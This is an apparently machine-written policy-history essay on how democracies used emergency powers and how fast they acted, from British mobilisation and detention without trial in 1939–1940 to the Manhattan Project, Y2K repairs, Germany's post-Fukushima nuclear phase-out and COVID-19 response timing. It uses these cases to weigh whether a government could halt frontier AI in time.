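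The armed forces grew quickly, from about half a million people on the eve of war to nearly 2¼ million by June 1940, but industry was much slower to mobilise. In *The First Phase*, Hancock and Gowing record that unemployment stayed above a million until April 1940, although nearly 1½ million people had left their jobs for the services by the end of March. Benjamin Haskel, who studied British unemployment insurance for American officials, reports that registered unemployment fell 40% between January and August 1939, during rearmament, then rose about 24% by January 1940.

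War spending also rose slowly. It averaged about £20 million a week in September 1939 and £34 million in February 1940, and part of the increase came from higher prices. By June 1941 it had reached £69 million a week.

Official estimates suggested an enormous shortage of workers. In December 1939 a committee calculated that the metal and engineering industries would need 70% more workers by September 1940 to meet the government's production targets. In May 1940 Lord Stamp, who was leading a review of the government's economic plans, estimated that the increase would be 20% at most. Hancock and Gowing warn that these estimates contained a lot of guesswork, because the supply departments had done their arithmetic carelessly. However, the gap was so large that even considerable errors would not account for all of it.

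Physical shortages caused some of the delay. By the summer of 1940 only two of the large new ordnance factories were ready to begin production, and machine tools and light alloys were sometimes scarce. Closing a furniture workshop would have been pointless before a munitions factory was ready to employ its workers.

Much of the rest was political. Arms firms were short of skilled workers above all. They could stretch their supply through "dilution", giving the simpler parts of skilled jobs to less skilled people. Engineering employers and the main engineering union had agreed terms for this in August 1939, and the War Cabinet adopted it as policy. But someone had to go into the factories to make sure it happened. The Ministry of Labour thought this was the Ministry of Supply's job, the Ministry of Supply refused it, and no department took it on until May 1940.

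Other measures stalled in similar ways. The government's training centres were still more than half empty in April 1940 because the Ministry of Labour treated them as a service for the unemployed. In September 1939 ministers asked for power to stop firms poaching each other's workers. Labour MPs and the unions objected, and the resulting Control of Employment Act required so much consultation that the ministry issued only one order under it, for some building trades.

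Ministers and officials remembered the labour unrest of the previous war, and the Ministry of Labour resisted anything that looked like a step towards industrial conscription, the power to order people into particular jobs. Donnelly, in *Wartime economy*, writes that Chamberlain's government was also reluctant to use the new powers because it disliked extensive controls on ideological grounds. The two explanations can both be true, since a government that dislikes controls has little reason to fight the unions for them.

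Historians still disagree about whether these months, known as the "phoney war", were idle. Hancock and Gowing write of a "lost opportunity", because it should have been easier to train workers during a quiet winter than in the months after the army's evacuation from Dunkirk. They then partly take this back, asking whether a task is easy when neither the government nor the unions have the will to do it. Postan's official history of war production is more favourable. Its chapter *From Peace to War, October 1938 to June 1940* describes a war industry that expanded rapidly in a country that had not yet fully mobilised.

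Figures support both views. Engineering and chemicals employed about 450,000 more people in June 1940 than a year earlier, and by then roughly three-quarters of the workers in engineering and allied industries were on government contracts, so this was hardly a period of idleness. But the government could have filled its training centres without building anything new, and that part of the delay is hard to excuse.

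### May 1940

Germany invaded Norway on 9 April 1940, and the British attempt to stop it soon failed. In a Commons vote on 8 May, after a debate on the campaign, Chamberlain's majority fell from more than 200 to 81. He resigned on 10 May, the day Germany attacked France and the Low Countries. Winston Churchill formed a coalition that included Labour and made Ernest Bevin, the leader of the country's largest trade union, Minister of Labour. According to Hancock and Gowing, Bevin could now do things that his predecessor, Ernest Brown, had not dared to attempt, if only because Brown feared Bevin.

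On 22 May 1940, with German tanks at the Channel coast, the government asked for power to make people place "themselves, their services and their property" at its disposal. Parliament granted it the same day in a second Emergency Powers Act.

Historians also disagree about how much the Act changed. UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940*, a short online account, reports that some historians see it as mainly a symbolic gesture meant to intimidate the enemy. Hancock and Gowing partly agree. They argue that the 1939 Act had already given the government complete power over property, so claiming it again in 1940 was "in part a gesture to the times". But the 1939 Act had ruled out industrial conscription, and the 1940 Act allowed it.

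Ministers' next steps suggest that the Act was more than a gesture. In June they brought in an effective order against employers poaching workers, and in July they banned most strikes with the agreement of union leaders. Bevin was slower to order individuals into jobs because he preferred persuasion. He did not begin tying workers to essential industries and registering civilians for war work on a large scale until March 1941, ten months after the government gained the power to do so.

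The law and the new coalition arrived within two weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Hancock and Gowing give most of the credit to the change in national mood and leadership, and think a purely economic explanation would fail. They were official historians writing soon after a victory, and a claim about national mood is hard to test. Unemployment had also begun to fall steadily in April, before Churchill took office. But the episode suggests that legal authority was not the main thing missing. Chamberlain's government had wide powers over industry from August 1939 and used them cautiously. It didn't ask for power over labour because it expected the unions to refuse.

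Even at the worst moment, Parliament did not agree to everything. That summer the government proposed special courts for areas under attack. MPs had accepted conscription of life and property in a day, but they debated these courts for three days, and the Lords took two more. The government never needed to use the courts.

Whether Britain mobilised in time depends on the deadline. It mobilised too late to help save France. After Dunkirk there were nominally about 1½ million soldiers in Britain, but barely half a million people, including Canadians, Australians and New Zealanders, had both the training and the equipment to fight an invading German army. The Channel, the navy and the air force gave the country time to produce the weapons it lacked.

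### Detention without trial

Regulation 18B allowed the Home Secretary to detain people without charge or trial. The government issued it on 1 September 1939, two days before Britain declared war, although Hoare had promised to wait until the country was involved in hostilities. Under the first version, the minister only had to be satisfied that detention was necessary. In October Dingle Foot, a Liberal MP who had pressed the government over the bill in August, moved to annul it. The government agreed to rewrite the regulation so that the minister needed "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile origins or associations, or had recently acted against public safety. The check that Hoare had offered Parliament was weak, but it led to a real concession within three months.

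Ministers made little use of Regulation 18B until May 1940, when they began to fear that Nazi sympathisers would help an invasion. On 22 May, the same day as the second Emergency Powers Act, they widened it to cover members of certain organisations. The next day police arrested Sir Oswald Mosley, leader of the British Union of Fascists. The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson found that the government detained just under two thousand British citizens under 18B during the war, most of them in the summer of 1940. It also interned more than 20,000 German, Austrian and Italian nationals under separate powers, many of them refugees from the Nazis.

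During the debate in August 1939, a member asked how the bill would affect MPs, and another called back, "The same as anybody else." One of the people later detained was a Conservative MP, Archibald Ramsay, whom the government held until 1944.

Detainees could put their case to an advisory committee, as Hoare had promised, but the Home Secretary did not have to follow its advice. Robert Liversidge, a businessman serving in the Royal Air Force, sued Sir John Anderson, the Home Secretary who had detained him, for false imprisonment and asked him to give his reasons. *Liversidge v Anderson* reached the House of Lords, then the highest court, in 1941.

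The case depended on the meaning of "reasonable cause to believe", the wording MPs had obtained in 1939. A judge could ask to see the evidence if a reasonable cause had to exist, but no court could check if the minister only had to think he had one. Four of the five judges chose the second meaning, which gave detainees hardly more protection than the version MPs had rejected. Lord Atkin dissented. He compared the majority's reasoning with Humpty Dumpty's claim that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean, and complained of judges who were "more executive minded than the executive". British courts later accepted his view. In 1980, nearly forty years after the ruling, another Law Lord, Lord Diplock, said that the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

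Hancock and Gowing conclude that MPs restrained the wartime government more effectively than judges did. Parliament made ministers modify several regulations and apply others more gently, and in 1944 it obtained a committee to examine new rules and orders. The rewriting of Regulation 18B partly supports their conclusion. But MPs could change a rule's wording more easily than they could help the people detained under it, because they did not see the evidence in individual cases. They also did not prevent the Home Secretary from closing the Communist *Daily Worker* in January 1941, and the paper stayed closed for more than a year and a half.

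### The return to normal

Britain held no general election during the war. The Parliament elected in November 1935 should have ended by late 1940, but both Houses extended it by a year five times, while the main parties agreed not to fight one another for vacant seats. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the government revoked Regulation 18B that month. The country voted in July. Churchill had held more power than any peacetime prime minister, but he left office at once when voters removed him.

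Economic controls lasted much longer. The wartime Emergency Powers Acts expired in February 1946, but Parliament had already passed a new law that kept many of the regulations in force to deal with shortages and reconstruction. The government rationed bread for the first time in 1946, and food rationing ended only in 1954. Irving's *The Political Economy of State Controls* dates the transition from war to peace to about 1945–1955. The wartime ban on strikes lasted until 1951, even though Hoare had promised in 1939 to keep labour disputes out of emergency regulations.

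Calling all of this an abuse of emergency powers would be unfair, because the shortages were real and voters had given a large majority to a Labour government that believed in economic planning. Identity cards are a better example of a wartime measure that simply continued after the war. Parliament created them in September 1939 under a separate Act, which was to stay in force until the government formally declared the emergency over. No government did, and the police got used to asking for the cards. In December 1950 a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. The judges upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely using a law passed for wartime security. The government abolished the cards in February 1952.

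The difference between the two laws is some evidence for sunset clauses. Parliament had to renew the main emergency powers every year, and they ended within ten months of victory in Europe. Identity cards needed no renewal and lasted six years longer. But the sunset clause did not stop Parliament from moving the economic controls into a new statute.

### What Britain later gave up

Governments maintained the War Book through the Cold War, when it covered dispersing government and mobilising reserves. *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year* (Allison, 2026) dates the practice's decline to after 1991, when officials stopped planning for general war. Mason dates its abandonment to 2004. Both may be right if the planning dwindled after 1991 and the government formally ended it in 2004.

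The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 replaced an emergency law of 1920 that governments had invoked repeatedly between the wars, mainly against strikes. Regulations made under Part II of the Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and people can challenge them in court. These limits are much closer to what MPs asked Hoare for in 1939 than to what he gave them.

During Covid, ministers relied on public health law and a new statute instead of Part II. If Clive Walker is right about why, the safeguards that make Part II harder to abuse also encourage a government in a hurry to look for another law with fewer conditions.

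Britain has since lost the experience it had in 1939, as well as the laws. Many ministers and officials then remembered how the state had run the previous war, and even they found the transition difficult. Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant, had sat on the War Book committee since 1935. Mason concludes from Wells's memoir that ministers could not manage the measures in the book without knowing how they depended on one another. For instance, evacuating children takes up trains that the army may need on the same day.

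The government is now trying to rebuild some of this. The head of the armed forces confirmed in April 2026 that work on a new War Book had begun. In September the armed forces minister, Louise Sandher-Jones, told Parliament that the government would rewrite the War Books by the end of the year, as part of a wider programme for home defence. The Defence Readiness Bill is further behind. Allison reports that the government has only promised to introduce it within the current Parliament.

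The War Book's current drafters have a harder job than their predecessors did in the 1930s. They have to fit emergency powers around human rights law and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the economy now depends far more on international finance and trade. Mason also doubts that a future government could count on a clear warning like the one in August 1939. An enemy might begin with sabotage and disinformation, and Britain could be well into a conflict before ministers agreed to open the War Book.

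## Three other national cases: building, repairing and halting a technology

Other democracies have had to act on dangers less obvious than the enemy Britain faced in 1939. Between 1939 and 1943 the United States converted its industry to war and began building an atomic bomb. In the late 1990s governments and companies repaired a fault in the way computers stored dates. In 2011 Germany shut nearly half of its nuclear reactors after an accident in Japan, then set dates for closing the rest.

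### The United States, 1939 to 1943

Einstein wrote his letter about uranium in August 1939, but the outbreak of war delayed its delivery. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Franklin Roosevelt, took it to the president on 11 October. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. His new committee met within ten days, and by 1 November it had recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments. Funding of $6,000 for Fermi's work arrived in February 1940.

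Physicists did not yet know whether a bomb was possible. The lighter kind of uranium, uranium-235, looked useful for making one, but it accounts for only about one uranium atom in 140. Nobody had enough of it to test whether it would explode, and the best laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. In 1939 Fermi thought there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". As late as May 1941, a review by the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a bomb could not be ready before 1945, and a second review in July did not promise any immediate applications.

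A British report changed the Americans' minds that summer. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry a bomb made from it, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out quickly whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but kept the decision on production for himself.

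Aschenbrenner dates the full-scale effort from December 1941, but Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale plants until 28 December 1942, more than three years after Sachs's visit. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* describes his approval as almost inevitable after a series of smaller commitments, and says that no single decision created the project. The government eventually spent more than $2 billion on the project.

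Most of the delay was spent establishing that the idea would work, a problem that even a legislature with perfect standby powers would have faced. Congress contributed little to the delay, because Roosevelt could authorise the research himself. In June 1940 he approved Bush's proposal for a new scientific committee in under ten minutes.

The project succeeded technically, but the danger that prompted it turned out to be much smaller than feared. Gosling reports that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and the Allies did not find this out until 1944. Given what the Allies knew in 1941, building the bomb as insurance was reasonable. It also left the world with a weapon that no government has been able to abolish.

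The warning of conventional war was much clearer. In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 men, and on manoeuvres some used broomsticks as rifles and trucks as tanks. Congress acted quickly after Germany defeated France in June 1940. In the second half of that year it appropriated $10.5 billion for munitions, nine times what the army and navy together had spent in the 1937 fiscal year (Gropman 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*).

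Congress was more reluctant to conscript people. In 1940, public opposition led Congress to limit the first peacetime draftees to twelve months of service, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. On 12 August 1941 the House voted 203 to 202 to keep them longer, as Voteview's *77th Congress > House > Vote 63* records. The vote was about how long men already in uniform would serve, although people often remember it as a vote on whether to have a draft at all. If the extension had failed, the army would still have had to start sending trained soldiers home that autumn.

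The narrow margin can support either side of the argument over whether democracies can act in time. The House acted before the United States was attacked, but Europe had been at war for nearly two years, and one changed vote would have stopped the measure. Less than four months later, the day after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, only one House member voted against declaring war. Veto player theory predicts sudden shifts like this after a large shock.

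Roosevelt also had trouble finding an organisation that could run the war economy. The dates of the first five bodies below come from the National Archives' *Records of the War Production Board*.

| Body | Established | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| War Resources Board | 9 August 1939 | Roosevelt abolished it after fifteen weeks |
| Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense | 29 May 1940 (revived) | It had no chairman and made little progress when Roosevelt was absent |
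| Office of Production Management | 7 January 1941 | It had only limited authority to decide what factories made first |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | 28 August 1941 | It was part of the previous office and also its superior |
| War Production Board | 16 January 1942 | It had sweeping powers but left military purchasing to the army and navy |
| Office of War Mobilization | 27 May 1943 | Its director could settle disputes between all the other agencies |

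The confusion had practical effects. When a factory had several urgent orders, officials gave the most important an A-1 rating. So many orders received that rating that officials had to add A-1-A, then a scale from A-1-A to A-1-J, then an AA band above all of those, before the system broke down. The services' joint munitions board also misjudged what they needed, estimating that an army of four million would require 25,000 tons of copper over two years when the real figure was nearly a million tons.

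This happened even though a 1920 Act had ordered the War Department to plan for industrial mobilisation, and officers had studied it for two decades. Gropman finds it sobering that the final supervisory agency still took almost four years to arrive. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war, admits that reorganisation lagged behind events but argues that the single powerful director some people demanded in 1940 was neither essential nor possible before Pearl Harbor. The Bureau had helped to design these agencies, so it had reason to be lenient. But it is probably right about the politics, because in 1940 many businesses still doubted there would be a war and did not want to build factories for one.

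Car manufacturing shows how much the attack on Pearl Harbor changed. The government's first cut, in 1941, was mild. Time magazine reported that the quota for the 1942 models would be about 4.16 million cars and trucks, down from an expected 5.2 million. American production had exceeded that quota in only six years. Officials tightened the limits in the autumn. After the attack they stopped civilian production altogether, and Gropman dates the last car to 10 February 1942, nine weeks later. The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration* gives the same date for Ford's last V-8.

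The industry, which had directly employed half a million people, went on to make more than half of the country's aircraft engines and 80% of its tanks and tank parts. This conversion had a head start because about 15% of American industrial production was already for military use when the country entered the war, according to *Defensive War*, another part of the Bureau's history.

American factories then went from making 309 tanks in 1940 to 29,500 in 1943, and from 5,865 aircraft in 1939 to 96,379 in 1944. War spending rose from under 2% of national output in 1939 to 40% in 1944. Gropman nevertheless rejects the idea of a production "miracle". The country had abundant raw materials and idle workers, and two oceans protected its factories from bombing. Total industrial output grew 45% between 1941 and 1944, only a little more than the 38% growth between 1921 and 1924. Much of the increase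 in weapons came from making fewer other goods and from new government-funded factories.

The war killed more than 400,000 Americans. The government also removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, the majority of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined most in camps. Historians disagree about how much everyone else gave up. Gropman notes that consumer spending rose and that people generally ate better than before the war. Price Fishback, in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*, replies that official prices don't reflect shortages and worse quality. After adjusting for these, he finds consumption per person stayed below its 1940 level throughout the war. Federal debt more than doubled, to 105% of GDP.

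The federal government did not get every power it sought. Roosevelt asked Congress in 1944 and again in 1945 for a law to direct civilians into war work, but Congress never agreed. Britain had passed such a law in a day in 1940. In 1943 local draft boards refused to follow a federal order to call up men in less essential jobs, and officials withdrew it.

### Did dictatorships mobilise more?

The economic historian Mark Harrison has compared the war economies of six great powers, two of them democracies. The spending figures below come from his 1998 book *The Economics of World War II*. The workforce figures are also his, as reproduced by Gropman, and the speeds come from his *What are the lessons for today from running a wartime economy?*, published by the Economics Observatory.

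| Country | Peak war spending as a share of national income | Share of working population in war industry or the armed forces, 1943 | Months to go from 25% to 75% of peak war output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | 35% | 16 |
| Britain | 55% | 45% | 24 |
| Soviet Union | 61% | 54% | 15 |
| Germany | 70% | 38% | nearly 42 |
| Japan | 76% | – | – |
| Italy | 23% | – | – |

Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union devoted a larger share of their income to the war than the two democracies, Britain and the United States. Italy, also a dictatorship, devoted much less. Britain put more of its workforce into the war than Germany did. The United States increased production almost as fast as the Soviet Union, which had been preparing since the 1920s.

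Some of these differences have little to do with the type of government. The Soviet Union was fighting an invasion, while the continental United States was almost untouched. A rich country can also produce more weapons from a smaller share of its income. And the shares reflect more than what each country's own people gave up, since Britain received large American supplies and Germany took goods from the countries it occupied.

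The last column starts counting only when a country has reached a quarter of its peak output, so it leaves out most of the time the United States spent arguing about whether to prepare. Germany looks slow partly because it armed early and so crossed the 25% mark sooner. The comparison is good evidence that democracies can mobilise on a huge scale once they are at war, but much weaker evidence of how soon they start. It also leaves out France, a democracy that Germany defeated in six weeks.

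### The year 2000 date fault

From the 1960s many programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 98 meant 1998. In 2000 these programs would read 00 as 1900, or fail altogether. A bank's computer working out the length of a loan from 1998 to 2002 would subtract 98 from 2 and get minus 96 years.

Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned about the problem in 1971. Few organisations acted, because they expected to replace their software long before it mattered. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, drew wider attention to it with an article in *Computerworld* in 1993. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, added it to its list of high-risk problems in February 1997. A year later, with just under 23 months left, President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs.

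By then people could see evidence of the danger for themselves. Some shops' tills had already crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000, and a grocer in Michigan sued its till supplier over this in 1997. Programmers could also set a computer's clock forward and see what happened.

Most of the work needed no new authority, since companies could repair their own software. The main legal obstacle was that a manufacturer might be sued if it told customers its product was safe and that proved wrong, so lawyers advised saying as little as possible. But a hospital could not plan without knowing whether its equipment would work.

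Clinton proposed a law to deal with this in July 1998 and signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act on 19 October. The Act largely protected companies from liability for honest mistakes in their statements about the date fault, but not for knowing lies. Companies could share information about repairs without breaking competition law, and could answer government surveys without the answers becoming public or being used against them in court. The protection covered only statements made up to July 2001. Another law, in July 1999, gave companies up to 90 days to deal with a fault before a customer could sue.

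Three months is quick for an Act of Congress, but this one was easy to agree on. It made disclosure safer without making it compulsory, and the only people who stood to lose much were those who might have wanted to sue. Separately, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, told listed companies to report on their preparations.

The repairs were simple but laborious. Programmers could expand each year to four digits or use "windowing", which has the computer read, for example, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The hard part was finding every date in millions of lines of old code and then testing the result. Systems also exchanged data, so a bank that had fixed all its own software could still receive bad dates from others.

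The federal government set its agencies a deadline of March 1999, nine months early, to leave time for testing. Congressman Stephen Horn published report cards grading each department from A to F. About nine in ten of the government's most important systems met the deadline, and almost all were ready by December. Congress had set aside $3.35 billion in emergency money in October 1998, so agencies did not have to wait for the ordinary budget.

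Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon temporarily lost the ability to process data from some spy satellites. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women and so misstated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the error until May.

The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the fault between 1995 and 2001, or roughly 1% of one year's GDP. About $8.5 billion of this was federal money. Worldwide estimates were several hundred billion dollars, but they were rough, partly because many companies replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway.

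The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of this money was wasted. Italy, Russia and many small businesses had prepared far less than large American organisations, yet they also had few problems. He thought it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke, except in the most critical systems. He also suspected that officials and consultants had reasons to exaggerate the danger, since nobody would blame them for spending too much.

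Defenders of the programme reply that these countries were not a fair comparison, because they relied less on old, custom-written software and acted late enough to install repairs already paid for and tested in America and Britain. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem, has argued that repair teams found many faults that would have caused serious damage. People also tend not to report small failures that they fix quickly.

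Both sides can be partly right. Banks and benefit agencies plainly had to repair systems that failed in tests. The case for checking every lift and photocopier was much weaker, and the experience of late starters suggests that such checks went too far. A proper test would have compared similar systems with and without repairs, but few people wanted to leave an important computer unrepaired, so successful prevention and a false alarm looked much the same on the day.

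### Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about 22% of its electricity, and its government had just extended their working lives.

Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended that extension on 14 March. The next day she announced that the seven oldest reactors would stop for three months while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth, Krümmel, already out of service after technical problems, would stay off. The eight accounted for about two-fifths of the country's nuclear capacity.

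Merkel's government believed it did not need a new law for this. Section 19 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed the authorities to halt a reactor temporarily if it broke the rules or posed a danger to life, health or property. In Germany the states supervise nuclear plants on the federal government's behalf. The eight reactors were in five states, all led by politicians from Merkel's own party or its Bavarian sister party. Any of these leaders might have objected, but none did.

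Making the closures permanent took a little longer. Merkel appointed an ethics commission, which reported on 30 May that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the phase-out law by 513 votes to 79 on 30 June, 111 days after the tsunami. It took effect on 6 August. The eight reactors never reopened, and the law set closing dates between 2015 and 2022 for the other nine.

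But Germany had already worked out most of this policy. In 2000, after decades of public protest, a government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated an end to nuclear power with the electricity companies. The resulting 2002 law banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last would probably have closed in the early 2020s. In December 2010 Merkel's coalition added eight years for the older reactors and fourteen for the newer ones. After Fukushima it largely went back to the earlier plan, which the opposition had written and the companies had once accepted.

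The 27 March election in Baden-Württemberg, one of the five states, also helped. Newspapers reported that the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, had privately told industrialists that the coming elections had influenced the shutdown, though he disputed the account. Merkel's party lost power there after almost 58 years, and a Green became the state's premier.

Operators could carry out the first stage by switching the reactors off or leaving them off. Krümmel was already off, and another of the eight had not run since 2007. Germany had enough spare generating capacity and imports to avoid blackouts. Replacing the remaining reactors took much longer. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany.

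The courts later found fault with both steps. In 2013 the highest administrative court in Hesse ruled that the state had acted unlawfully when it ordered the energy company RWE to shut its two reactors at Biblis. Officials had not given RWE a hearing or shown that the conditions in Section 19 were met. An accident in Japan was not in itself evidence of a danger at Biblis. The federal administrative court let the ruling stand. But E.ON had obeyed its orders without going to court, and partly for that reason a court in Hanover rejected its claim for about €380 million in 2016.

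By contrast, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the permanent law in December 2016. The judges accepted that parliament could respond to a change in public attitudes to risk even though Fukushima had revealed no new defect in German reactors. But they ruled that parliament had violated the companies' property rights in two ways. It had left RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall unable to use all the electricity allowances granted in 2002. Some companies had also invested in their plants because of the extension, which the government withdrew three months later.

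Parliament first tried to fix this in 2018, but its attempt failed another challenge in the same court two years later. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion, including €1.43 billion to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE. Vattenfall also dropped a separate claim it had brought before an international tribunal in Washington in 2012. No court ordered a reactor to restart during the decade of litigation.

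Critics think the decision itself was a mistake. German reactors did not face tsunamis, and the government's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May 2011 that they were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from roughly 1,100 deaths a year caused by air pollution. Even the highest estimates of the accident and waste costs that Germany avoided were far smaller. Their 2022 version gave a lower cost but reached the same conclusion.

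Supporters of the phase-out correctly point out that renewable energy grew quickly and that Germany burned much less coal in 2020 than in 2010, but it could have burned even less if the reactors had kept running. Their better argument is that the public would not accept the risks of nuclear power. Germany had no permanent store for nuclear waste, and many people were unwilling to live with even a small chance of a disaster that could make a region uninhabitable. The average harm from past accidents may also be a poor guide to the next one. Still, the deaths from coal smoke were predictable in 2011, and the government gave them little weight when it decided.

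### Comparing the three

Each government moved fastest where others had already done much of the work. American carmakers had the factories and skilled workers, and British physicists had done the calculation that persuaded Bush. Programmers knew how to fix dates in software. German politicians had a nine-year-old phase-out plan. Where such preparation was missing, as with American plans for controlling raw materials, governments could not quickly make up for it, even when the need was urgent.

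It also mattered how easy each threat was to recognize. The Y2K date fault had a known deadline, and anyone could test for it. The atomic bomb was at first a theoretical possibility, and the US government took two years to conclude that it was a serious one. Germans saw the Fukushima disaster on television, but the disaster did not establish how dangerous German reactors were. The slow American start on the bomb is probably the closest guide to how quickly a government would recognize a threat from a technology that only experts can assess and that has not yet caused visible harm.

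Germany's nuclear phase-out is the closest guide to halting a technology, but it was unusually easy. The government knew where all 17 reactors were, four companies ran them, and nobody could copy one and hide it. France and Britain gained no military advantage when Germany closed its plants, so Germany did not need their agreement. A government trying to halt frontier AI could not count on any of these conditions. It would also face lawsuits, but the German record suggests that a state can shut something down first and settle the compensation later if it can afford to pay.

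These three cases can't show how often democracies act in time, because in all three the government did something. They also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of democracy, or of a prepared plan. Even for a single event, the conclusion depends on which country is studied. Germany decided to close its reactors after Fukushima, but other democracies received the same warning on the same day and responded differently. Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power in June 2011, and Switzerland decided not to replace its reactors when they wore out. Britain, France and the United States reviewed their safety rules and kept their reactors running. Japan, where the accident happened, shut down all its reactors and began restarting them in 2015.

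## Comparisons between countries: speed, abuse and lasting damage

The Fukushima accident was a distant warning for most governments, but COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months. Governments also chose from similar measures, such as closing schools and banning gatherings. Researchers could therefore compare how quickly governments acted and how they used their emergency powers.

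### Speed during COVID-19

In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) followed 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. They recorded when each government introduced any of five nationwide measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country and running public information campaigns. They counted the days from each country's first reported case and used a statistical model to estimate what raised or lowered a government's chance of adopting a measure on a given day, if it had not already done so.

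The democracy scores came from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks more than 3,000 experts to rate features such as election fairness and press freedom in countries they know. A statistical model combines their ratings into indices, with higher scores for more democratic countries.

Nearly 80% of the governments adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their outbreaks, hospitals and populations differed widely. A country's chance of adopting a measure on a given day rose by about 32% for each government in its region that had already adopted it. It fell by about 6% for each extra point on a 100-point democracy scale, mainly because stronger democracies took longer to close schools and workplaces.

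The six per cent reduction compounds with each point, so on this estimate a country ten points more democratic than another was only about half as likely to act on a given day. The 95% confidence interval for a ten-point difference runs from about 72% less likely to about 1% less likely, so it only just excludes no effect.

Sebhatu and colleagues found that a country's own death rate predicted its decisions poorly, and they conclude that governments were largely copying one another. Stronger democracies acted more slowly overall but responded more to what their neighbours did. Copying is hard to prove, however, because neighbours also exchange travellers and infections, so they might have acted at about the same time without watching each other.

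In *Rights and Deaths*, Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) compared how far Covid-19 had spread in democracies and autocracies when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, ordered lockdowns and shut workplaces. Democracies reacted later than autocracies, and the most solidly democratic countries were particularly slow. But once the threat of death became severe enough, many democracies took the same measures as autocracies. Democracies also differed greatly from one another, in ways that Cheibub and colleagues could not explain.

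Later findings are mixed. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) used daily data from 173 countries up to October 2021 and also found that democracies acted more slowly and imposed milder restrictions. But in a comparison of 152 countries by Chen and colleagues, included in the review *COVID-19 and democracy*, democracy did not significantly predict how fast a government responded.

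### Why the comparison is difficult

Researchers may disagree partly because they start counting from different dates. A country that found its first case in January had no foreign lockdowns to copy, while one that found its first case in mid-March could close its schools within days because other countries were already doing so. Counting from the first case makes the second country look much faster, even if both closed their schools on the same date.

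*Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* shows how misleading it can be to judge a government's speed by the days since its country's first case. Among countries that acted within the study's time limit, national school closures came an average of 13 days after the first case, and national lockdowns came after 21. Countries with high scores for health preparedness took an average of 22 days to act, while those with low scores took 10. Well-prepared countries tended to be rich and well connected, so the virus probably reached them early and their laboratories found it sooner, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than preparation slowing their governments down.

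State capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, also complicates the comparison. Established democracies tend to have more of it, so it is easy to mistake its effects for those of democracy. It can also either speed up or delay a response. An effective government can organise a lockdown quickly, but one with plenty of hospital beds may feel able to wait, and Sebhatu and colleagues found that countries with more beds did act later. Studies disagree even about the effect of wealth. Redlin found that richer countries responded faster, but *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* reports simple averages in which poorer countries were faster.

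Measuring response time from the first domestic case also leaves out much of the recognition stage. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and most OECD governments waited about six more weeks before imposing their main restrictions. Studies that use this measure can't show whether democracies heeded the news from China better or worse than autocracies did.

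Deaths are even harder to compare than dates. While the pandemic was still spreading, *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* tested many possible explanations for differences in death rates. Government effectiveness, trust and corruption were associated with deaths in the directions theory predicts, but having a populist or female leader was not. The results suggested that state capacity mattered more than a government's accountability to its citizens, though the pattern could have changed as the disease spread.

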